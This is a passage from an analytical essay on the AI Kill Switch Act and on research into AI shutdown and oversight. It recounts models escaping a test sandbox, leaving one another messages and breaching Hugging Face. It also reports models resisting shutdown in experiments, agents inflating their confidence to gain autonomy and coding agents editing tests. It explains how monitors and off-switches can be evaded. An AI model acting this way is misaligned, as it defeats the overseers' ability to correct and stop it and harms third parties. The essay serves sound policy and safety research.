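The threshold for deaths and losses is easy to defend in court but slow to reach. If an AI that recommends drug doses in 50 hospitals causes one extra death a month, it will reach the threshold after ten months, and only if somebody connects the deaths at different hospitals. Until then, the Secretary would need evidence of one of the other incidents.

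Concealment can trigger an order before anyone is hurt, but the AI systems that are best at hiding things are the least likely to trigger one. Sandbagging creates the same weakness in company thresholds such as Anthropic's. The bill doesn't require companies to monitor their systems, and they must report an incident only once they become aware of it, so a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. The Secretary can demand documents and open an investigation, but needs some reason to suspect there is something to find.

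Loss of control is the broadest trigger. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes it as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The bill's definition gives several serious examples, such as a system that subverts its monitoring or gains access to its own weights, but it sets no minimum level of risk. A coding agent that edits a test so that a faulty program passes is also pursuing an unintended goal. Current models often take such shortcuts, so companies would have to either report many trivial incidents or decide for themselves which ones the law was meant to cover.

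### The order, the appeal and the fines

A company must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines whether a covered incident has occurred, and can then order a proportionate response. The Secretary acts through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

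The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred, although a credible risk is enough for the graduated responses that companies might have to prepare. Supporters have described the emergency power as wider than this. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe.

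Once it receives an order, the company has to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check this by audit, inspection or other means. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence for investigators and allows a mistaken shutdown to be reversed. But a stored copy of a dangerous model has to be protected from thieves and other AI systems.

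The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but has to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order. Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense because an AI agent can do a lot of damage in a week. But if the order is a mistake, a company earning $50 billion a year from the system would lose about $960 million of revenue in seven days, and the bill offers no compensation. It also sets no expiry date for orders and no test for lifting them.

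After notice and a chance for a hearing, the Secretary can fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violates the law, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the emergency provisions. For a company that earns $500 million a year, the higher daily fine is about two weeks' revenue. It may not deter a much larger company, because the maximum comes to $7.3 billion a year. A company that makes more than that from a system, after running costs, would lose less by paying the fine than by switching the system off. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

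None of these penalties gives the AI itself a reason to comply. Suppose an AI values standing down at 20, a successful escape from shutdown at 100, and a failed attempt at 0. If it has a 30% chance of escaping, resisting is worth 30, so it will resist whether the fine on its developer is $2 million or $20 million. The fine helps only if it leads the developer to build a better switch. If the developer moves the shutdown controls to equipment the AI can't reach, and the chance of escape falls to 10%, resisting is worth 10 and the AI does better by standing down.

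This limits what an order can achieve when an AI is already interfering with a shutdown. The company has already given the instruction without success, and the Secretary would be ordering the same company to try again. The bill doesn't extend the emergency power to a separate firm that owns the data center, although that firm might be able to cut the electricity.

### Would the OpenAI incident have counted?

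Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The internal test measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards. The models were looking for answers to the test.

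Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the bill's posted draft is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The breach therefore made the bill more urgent but did not prompt it. Coincidentally, the intrusion was already under way on July 13.

OpenAI later published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A model built only for internal research was responsible for most of the activity. Many copies working on separate tasks found a way to leave one another messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some copies recognized that they were attacking a real company and continued, while others refused to take part. OpenAI attributes the behavior partly to training that rewarded similar shortcuts, and partly to tasks that the models could not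 solve and had no good way to give up on.

This breach would fit the bill's definition of loss of control fairly well if the bill did not exclude testing. OpenAI had not intended its models to attack outside companies, and the models had bypassed restrictions without permission. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two obstacles: the breach began inside a structured test, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

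The exclusion could cover everything the models did to pass the test, since they were being tested throughout. Or it could stop applying once they left the controlled environment, which would make what happened on Hugging Face's systems a real intrusion. The second reading is more sensible and has some support in the text, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI could have argued that its evaluation still qualified after the models escaped.

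It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the unreleased model. The bill defines a covered system by the cost of its computing power, which could include a research model, but it defines a covered company as one that offers "such technology" to others and earns revenue from it. OpenAI's sales of other models could bring the research model under the law if that phrase refers to all of a company's expensive systems, but the research model is exempt if the phrase refers to each system separately. Even on the narrower reading, the bill might have applied to some of the activity, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not confined to internal research, also played a smaller part in the intrusion.

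The Act might have covered some of the earlier behavior more easily than the breach itself. The models had already been exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in May and June, during training, which is not obviously a form of testing. A team at OpenAI saw signs of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand its significance. If the company "became aware" when that team did, its report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the breach. If it became aware when a security alert led to an investigation on July 19, the report would have been due in early August.

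A shutdown order would probably have added little by then. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The models had regained internet access on July 8, so this phase of the incident lasted 11 days, less than the 15 days the bill allows for a report.

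Monitoring would have helped. OpenAI concluded that its existing system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody had applied that system to these tests. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, and it eventually wants to automate these pauses. That would be a much faster tripwire than anything in the bill, though OpenAI can change it at any time.

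The exclusion is legitimate because developers need to provoke dangerous behavior to study it, and a company that had to report every sabotage attempt in a test might run fewer tests. But models have also escaped from tests that OpenAI did not run. In August, OpenAI learned from the UK government's AI Security Institute that models had gone beyond the scope of another cyber evaluation in 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Lieu and Moran could keep most of the exclusion's benefit by adding that it ends as soon as a system affects computers or people outside the test.

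### What a shutdown leaves behind

Shutting down a model, like cancelling an agent's access token, doesn't undo what it has already done. During the OpenAI incident, the models collected passwords and access keys, used accounts on other services, and copied some private test data to a public page. Switching off the model would not have disabled those keys or taken the data down. Other companies had to do some of that work, and they could start only once they knew what had happened.

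The bill's duty to notify is too narrow for this purpose. It covers operators and users of the AI system, who may lose service because of the order, but a company that the system has attacked might be neither. OpenAI said it was contacting the affected services directly, which the bill would not have required. Requiring a company to tell known victims at the same time as its customers would be a small change, and probably more useful in a case like this than a larger fine.

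If thousands of businesses use the same model, an order to one developer to shut it down also interrupts all of them at once. They may have let go of the people who could take over, since relying on an AI tends to encourage this. Switching to an earlier version can reduce the disruption if that version doesn't share the fault. The bill lets the Secretary require the developer to prepare for such a switch, but it doesn't require a hospital or a bank to keep a way of working without the model.

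### Who should hold the switch

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that kill switch proposals leave dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. On paper, the AI Kill Switch Act answers each question. The company keeps the switch, the Secretary can order the company to act, and the four kinds of incident define when using it is justified. The answer about timing is the weakest, because the Act defines loss of control so broadly.

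The company knows the system best and can act within minutes, but it shouldn't decide alone because it loses revenue by stopping, while much of the harm from continuing falls on others. The Secretary doesn't lose that revenue and can legally overrule the company, but depends on it for most of the evidence. The Secretary may also hesitate for political reasons, since everyone would notice if payments stopped working after an order, but nobody could be sure that the order had prevented a disaster.

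The Secretary could also be too willing to act. Most large AI systems have at some point done something their developers did not intend, so an administration that disliked a company could probably find an incident to cite. The proportionality requirement, the mandatory report to Congress after each order, and court review would all restrain such an administration. An expiry date would restrain it further. If orders lapsed after, for example, 14 days unless a judge extended them, the government would have to defend its decision to someone outside the administration.

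The federal government has already found a way to shut down AI systems without this bill. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates that action to June 12. A dedicated law with stated conditions and a right of appeal would be better than improvising with an export law. The sponsors present the bill as a response to both that action and the OpenAI incident, but it is unclear whether its emergency power would have applied to either. The testing exclusion might have ruled it out for OpenAI. Having dangerous abilities is not a covered incident, so Commerce might still have needed the export law for Anthropic's systems.

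O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, objects to requiring the switch at all, arguing that it would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and to which it would have had a spare key. Critics feared that others would exploit the key, and the project failed. The comparison is only partly fair, because the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with the company and give the government no key. But an attacker who gained access to those controls could interrupt every service that relied on the model. An AI might also gain access and disable them. OpenAI's models obtained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, so a switch needs to be out of reach of the systems it is meant to stop.

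Supporters reply that a reliable switch would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares it to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and expects developers with good controls to win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, companies would have a commercial reason to build the switch even without a fine. They would have less reason to use it on a profitable product, so the government's power to order them to use it matters more there.

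Congress also has to decide how much power to leave to the states. Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace state ones, but he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. In November, Trahan outlined a revision that would keep more protective state laws. A state with its own reporting rule could learn of an incident that a federal official preferred to ignore, but the power to order a nationwide shutdown would be hard to divide among 50 states.

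A similar proposal has already stalled in the Senate. In September, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Any one senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, did so (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had described three AI bills in Congress that week, none with a timetable for a vote.

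In late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. If it lapses, he could reintroduce it with more influence, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will hold the majority in the new Congress.

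## Giving an AI reasons to accept shutdown

A legal duty to maintain a shutdown switch, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, can lower an AI's chance of escaping, but the AI still has a reason to try. The alternative is to build an AI for which successful resistance (W in the compliance condition) is worth no more than standing down (C), so that it would comply even if it were certain to win.

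### The off-switch game

A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to keep itself running even if it places no value on its own survival. Most goals create the same incentive. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would change if the robot were trying to serve a person without knowing exactly what that person wanted.

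In their game, the robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act without asking, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human its plan and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

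Both players receive the same payoff, so the robot gains nothing by acting against the human's interests. A rational human lets the robot go ahead only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Without the human, the robot has to act or switch off based on its average estimate, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse than this, and it is better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

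Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a bulk order worth +10 to the firm with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Placing the order is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a manager who knows the firm's needs approves the order if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Because waiting is worth the most, the agent leaves its off switch alone without any threat or payment.

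This works only if the agent treats the manager's decision as information. If the manager stopped half of all orders at random, waiting would be worth −1, and the agent would do better to switch itself off. Waiting must also cost the firm little. An agent that is 95% sure of the +10 gets 8.5 by acting and 9.5 by waiting for a manager who never errs, so it will act alone if the delay costs the firm more than 1.

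### When the AI is surer than the human is reliable

Real managers make mistakes. Suppose the agent is 99% sure the order is worth +10, and the manager makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time.

| Choice | 60% sure of +10, manager never errs | 99% sure of +10, manager errs a fifth of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place the order | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the manager | 6 | 7.9 |

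The agent now does better by placing the order itself. In general, if p is its confidence in the +10 and e is the manager's error rate, it prefers waiting to acting only when

10pe < 20(1 − p)(1 − e).

The left side is what the firm loses when the manager stops good orders, and the right side is what it saves when the manager stops bad ones. With e at 0.2, deference ends once p passes about 0.89. At p = 0.99, deference would require the manager to be wrong less than 2% of the time. Managers would therefore have to become more reliable as the agent becomes more confident, which probably won't happen.

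Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is driving a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. The car is right to ignore the toddler, and the agent might also be right to ignore the manager if its 99% confidence is justified. But the people overseeing a very capable AI may be unable to tell whether its confidence is justified, and an off switch is most useful when the AI is wrong.

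Their second theorem covers a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as U rises, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to the stakes. In the main example, the human errs mostly when the stakes are low. When the model's β is 5, the human wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 45% of the time, but an action worth 10 only about 12% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

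Designers could keep an AI artificially unsure of what people want, but this makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and making it defer more reduced its usefulness faster when it had more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only through the off switch. A purchasing agent could learn what the firm wants from sales records and old emails, so it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

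### Mistakes the AI cannot see

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already described a broader goal than leaving an off switch alone. A corrigible AI tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and it repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

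They doubted that uncertainty about people's preferences would be enough to make an AI accept shutdown. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximize people's satisfaction, and assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI might study whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and then resist a shutdown that would stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction was the right thing to maximize.

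*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a simple example of this problem. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. The AI's formula for the human's payoff is correct in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a programmer has reversed a sign, so the AI calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

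The human loses 50 in half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than the 2 the human could gain at best. Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey, because the faulty AI has no reason to. The theorem about waiting doesn't apply, since it assumes the AI reasons from a correct model of what the human might want.

If separate code forces the AI to obey a shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action and shut down any AI that does otherwise. This is worth 0.9 on average. Programmers then have to get one small piece of code right instead of an entire model of human preferences. But Carey also shows that a faulty AI that knows about the override may avoid situations where the override works.

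### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a human wants to delete some files, and an AI has obtained code for the job. The payoff from running the code depends on the computer's operating system and the type of code.

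| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The human knows only the version, and the AI knows only the type of code. If the AI always waits, the human should approve the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So an AI should sometimes bypass the human, even if the human is perfectly rational and the AI shares all of the human's goals.

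A rule that the AI must always wait would reduce the payoff by 0.75 in this example. The rule may still be worthwhile, because a human who sees an AI bypass the switch can't easily tell whether it did so to help.

Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the AI less, sometimes makes the AI defer less. Limited communication can have the same effect. But if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. In this example, the AI only has to say whether the code is legacy or modern, which raises the average payoff to 2. Full communication gets harder as the capability gap grows, because a manager may not be able to follow everything the AI knows about a complicated order.

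### Removing the preference for staying on

Designers could try to change how much an AI values staying on, rather than make it unsure about its goals. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very capable AI could take control of the detonator, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether it goes off. One way is to compensate the AI for shutdown with exactly what it would have gained by continuing.

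Soares and colleagues show why shutdown must be worth exactly as much to the AI as continuing. Suppose an AI expects 100 from continuing, there is a 50% chance that people will press the shutdown button, and the AI can prevent this by giving up 10. If shutdown is worth 20 to the AI, leaving the button alone is worth 60 and interfering is worth 90. If shutdown is worth 200, the AI gains by getting people to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. At 100 it has no reason to do either. But Carey notes that an AI might still gain slightly by reusing the button's hardware for something else, which would be enough to tip its decision. An indifferent AI also has no reason to keep the button in working order.

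*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that care how well they do before shutdown but have no preference about when shutdown comes. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each shutdown time is.

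Suppose an AI is drafting a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance that it will be shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance that it will be shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. The AI could spend effort to cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but this would lower the two scores to 3 and 8. An AI that maximized its expected score would do this, because that score would rise from 6 to 6.5. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because its draft would score lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

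Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up the benefits of working longer, and that this loss has no upper limit. The objection is less serious for a partial delegation, because the mayor's staff can grant more time if it would be worthwhile, and they want to avoid an agent that extends its own time.

The difficulty Carey found with indifference may be more serious here. Suppose dismantling the shutdown equipment would free computing power that raised the speech's score by 0.1, whether shutdown came early or late. An agent that ignores the probabilities of the two shutdown times would dismantle the equipment. The designers would need a separate way to prevent this.

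In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. People would lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the ability against anyone. The goal would therefore act as a tripwire that the AI has a reason to set off. An AI facing an ordinary capability threshold, by contrast, may have a reason to hide what it can do.

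People gain leverage in this arrangement by withholding shutdown instead of threatening it. Soares and colleagues had warned that an AI that wants to be shut down might harm people until they shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem isn't so serious, partly because people who notice such an attempt can let the AI shut down at once. That answer is weaker if a hospital or a power grid depends on the AI, since people would have a reason to keep it running. Goldstein and Robinson also acknowledge that training could produce the wrong goal. An AI might learn to value pressing the shutdown button rather than shutting down, and disable the button so that it could keep pressing it.

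### Agents that report their own confidence

In the off-switch game, the robot waits when it is unsure. In practice, an overseer may have to ask an agent how sure it is, and let it act alone if its answer is above some threshold. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that this gives the agent an incentive to overstate its confidence. They consider three properties:

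- Helpfulness: the agent chooses the best action.
- Calibration: its reported confidence equals its true chance of success.
- Autonomy: it acts without asking for human approval.

If some tasks are too hard for the agent to do reliably, it can fully achieve any two of helpfulness, calibration and autonomy, but not all three. A helpful and calibrated agent has to ask permission when it is unsure. A helpful and autonomous agent exaggerates its confidence. A calibrated and autonomous agent sticks to actions it is confident about, even when another would be better.

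Suppose the purchasing agent reports a chance of success r for an order whose true chance is p, and the firm approves any order with a reported chance of at least 90%. Training subtracts (r − p)² from the agent's score to encourage honesty, and adds 0.05 for each approved order. If the true chance is 80%, an honest report leaves the score unchanged, while a report of 90% raises it by 0.04 (0.05 for approval minus 0.01 for inaccuracy). Exaggerating raises the score for any order with a true chance between about 68% and 90%, and the manager would see the same 90% for all of them.

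The agent doesn't need to plan any of this. Lovén and colleagues show that, for a broad class of policies, standard training moves reports away from the truth as soon as autonomy carries any reward. An experiment covering 540 configurations supported their predictions, as did repeats on two more families of open-weight models. Halving the size of an exaggeration also roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it.

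Adjusting the approval rule doesn't solve the problem, because in much of their model the overseer's best rule is a sharp threshold, which creates the incentive. They identify two solutions, commitment and separation of roles. Both preserve helpfulness and calibration but give up full autonomy. A firm might separate the roles by using a second system, which gains nothing from approvals, to estimate each order's chance of success.

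### Do language models stop when people tell them to?

Researchers have mostly tested a simpler question with language models, which is whether they allow a shutdown when told to. In May 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models basic math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Import AI (2025) reports that when the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, every Claude, Gemini and Grok model complied. Three OpenAI models sometimes resisted: codex-mini in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1.

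Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that increasingly explicit instructions reduced resistance but did not end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) expanded the experiment to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Thorstad summarizes the results for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, they resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding the instruction lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Grok 4 was told to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished, it still resisted in 67% of trials. The rate fell to 2% only when the researchers added that this instruction took priority over all others.

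Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. This is inconvenient for a firm that wants one shutdown rule to cover every task.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were confused about priorities, not trying to survive. The researchers ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of runs with no advance warning and in 84% when they told it beforehand to allow shutdown. When they made clear that shutdown took priority over the math and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied when they said they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same instructions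 worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

A commenter replied that an AI can follow clear instructions and still reason that staying on would help with its task. On this view, the instructions only outweigh that reasoning, and may stop doing so as training on longer tasks strengthens it. A comment in response argued that a general drive toward self-preservation isn't needed to explain the results, because a model that cares about its current task would behave the same way.

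The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, people can't rank every pair of instructions that might conflict, as Google DeepMind also recognizes. And 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%, which could matter for an operator that issues thousands of stop requests a day.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in more realistic settings. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents at work and observed how a model responded. The 63,000 tests covered seven models, six kinds of request and three collections of programming work. One collection, SWE-chat, came from real developers' sessions.

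A model could check a digital signature to confirm that a shutdown request came from its authorized operator. With this check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repair tasks), 1.4% on SWE-chat, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks). The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the check. In a third set, they hid fake shutdown requests in files the model read while working, and counted stopping as a mistake. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

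| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request (of 32) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

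Without a way to verify shutdown requests, a model that stops readily for its operator tends to stop for an impostor too. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request but obeyed 26 of the 32 fake ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests but also almost a quarter of the real ones. With a signature check, Fable 5 ignored none of the real requests. An authenticated shutdown channel therefore seems to be one of the cheaper improvements a firm can make, and it doesn't require changing the AI's goals.

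Models did not always comply after verifying a shutdown request. On SWE-chat, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When a shutdown request mentioned that the budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi K3 treated the request as a reason to hurry. But a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behavior.

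These low rates are encouraging for ordinary work, but Biyani and colleagues note that they tested only what happens after a request arrives. A model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals that came from the task, so the results provide little evidence about an AI that acquired a harmful goal in training. The models may also have recognized the tests, since other AI systems that judged the transcripts found the two benchmarks easy to identify as evaluations, though SWE-chat was harder to identify.

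### Does training for compliance carry over?

Theory gives a reason to doubt that an AI trained to accept shutdown in familiar situations would accept it in new ones. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that has learned a set of rewards consistent with its training and faces an unfamiliar situation. The agent can shut down or move to states that it can keep returning to. For an agent that values the future enough, shutdown is the best choice only if it has a higher reward than every such state. With nine such states, and all the possible rewards equally likely, the agent would choose shutdown at most one time in ten.

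Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these rewards are equally likely. Models learn general features of situations, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Thorstad also argues that a shutdown request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, which an AI that cares about people would take into account. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness. An AI that is sure of itself, or wrong about what people want, may learn little from the request.

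Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that it would be hard to shut down an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, and the math experiments are indeed weak evidence for that claim. But partial delegation also requires an AI to comply in less extreme cases, such as when the purchasing firm needs to stop its agent over a bad steel order.

The most direct evidence on training comes from work on Thornley's proposal. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. first tried it on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The training method gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a choice of shutdown time, so it learns to vary that choice while still doing as well as it can in the time it has. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) applies the method to more sophisticated grid agents. On new grids, these agents did 11% to 18% better than conventionally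 trained ones, measured relative to the best possible result for the length of time they chose.

In the same paper, researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on choices whose outcomes were certain, then tested them on gambles like the one about the mayor's speech. The average probability that a model would give something up to influence its shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which this was the model's most likely answer fell from more than half to 1% or less. So the training carried over to a new kind of question, though the models still gave substantial probability to the wrong answer.

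The method has not been shown to work on stronger models. The language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* each have about 8 billion parameters and chose between labeled options, with no real shutdown to avoid. The paper presents the results as early evidence that leading AI companies could use the method. In the *ShutdownMod* tests, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 complied more often than the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B when they could verify requests, so greater capability does not always bring more resistance. But different companies trained these models in different ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the training made the difference. A better test would apply one method to a series of increasingly capable models and give each a chance to influence whether the shutdown request is sent.

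## Monitoring a stronger AI with a weaker, trusted one

An AI that accepts every shutdown request can still do harm if nobody knows when to send one. Trusted monitoring is meant to solve this by having a trusted monitor, usually a weaker AI, read everything a firm's most capable system does and pass suspicious cases to people, who decide whether to intervene. The firm can then delegate authority before anyone has shown that the stronger system is safe.

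Suppose the purchasing agent places 2,000 orders a week and the managers have time to examine 20. If they pick at random, they have a 1% chance of examining a given bad order. If they instead examine the 20 orders that a monitor scores as most suspicious, and a bad order makes that list half the time, their chance rises to 50%. The monitor also reads the small orders, so it could have noticed the agent splitting up large ones. It doesn't need to negotiate as well as the agent, because spotting a bad order is often easier than arranging a good one.

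Monitoring can also reduce what the agent expects to gain from resisting. The purchasing agent complies as long as its chance of resisting successfully is no more than 40%. Even if nothing else could stop it, a monitor that caught 60% of attempts would be enough to keep it compliant, provided managers acted on each alert in time.

### Why a better monitor is harder to trust

People can trust a weak monitor because it probably couldn't deceive them if it tried. But when the firm upgrades its purchasing agent, the old monitor may no longer understand what the new agent is doing. If the firm upgrades the monitor too, a monitor able to understand the new agent might also be able to help it deceive the firm. The firm would then have to establish that the monitor is trustworthy, which is what it had hoped to avoid having to do for the agent.

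monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, list claims that a developer should be able to support about its monitors. Among them are that the monitors cover every internal use of its agents, that they would detect an agent running outside the developer's control, and that they are themselves trusted. A weaker monitor makes the claim about trust easier to support and the claim about detection harder. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn, so it isn't obvious that these monitors are weak enough to be trusted for that reason alone.

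The severity of the dilemma depends on how quickly a monitor becomes less effective as the capability gap between it and the monitored system grows. If a monitor could oversee a much more capable agent, firms could keep using old, well-understood models as monitors for years.

### Rating the two sides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. In their experiments one AI, the Guard, tries to oversee another, the Houdini, which tries to get past it. If their ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

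p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and p is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 200 points ahead, p is 24%, and if it is 800 ahead, p is 1%. To win 60% of the time, as the purchasing firm's monitor must, the Guard has to be about 70 points ahead.

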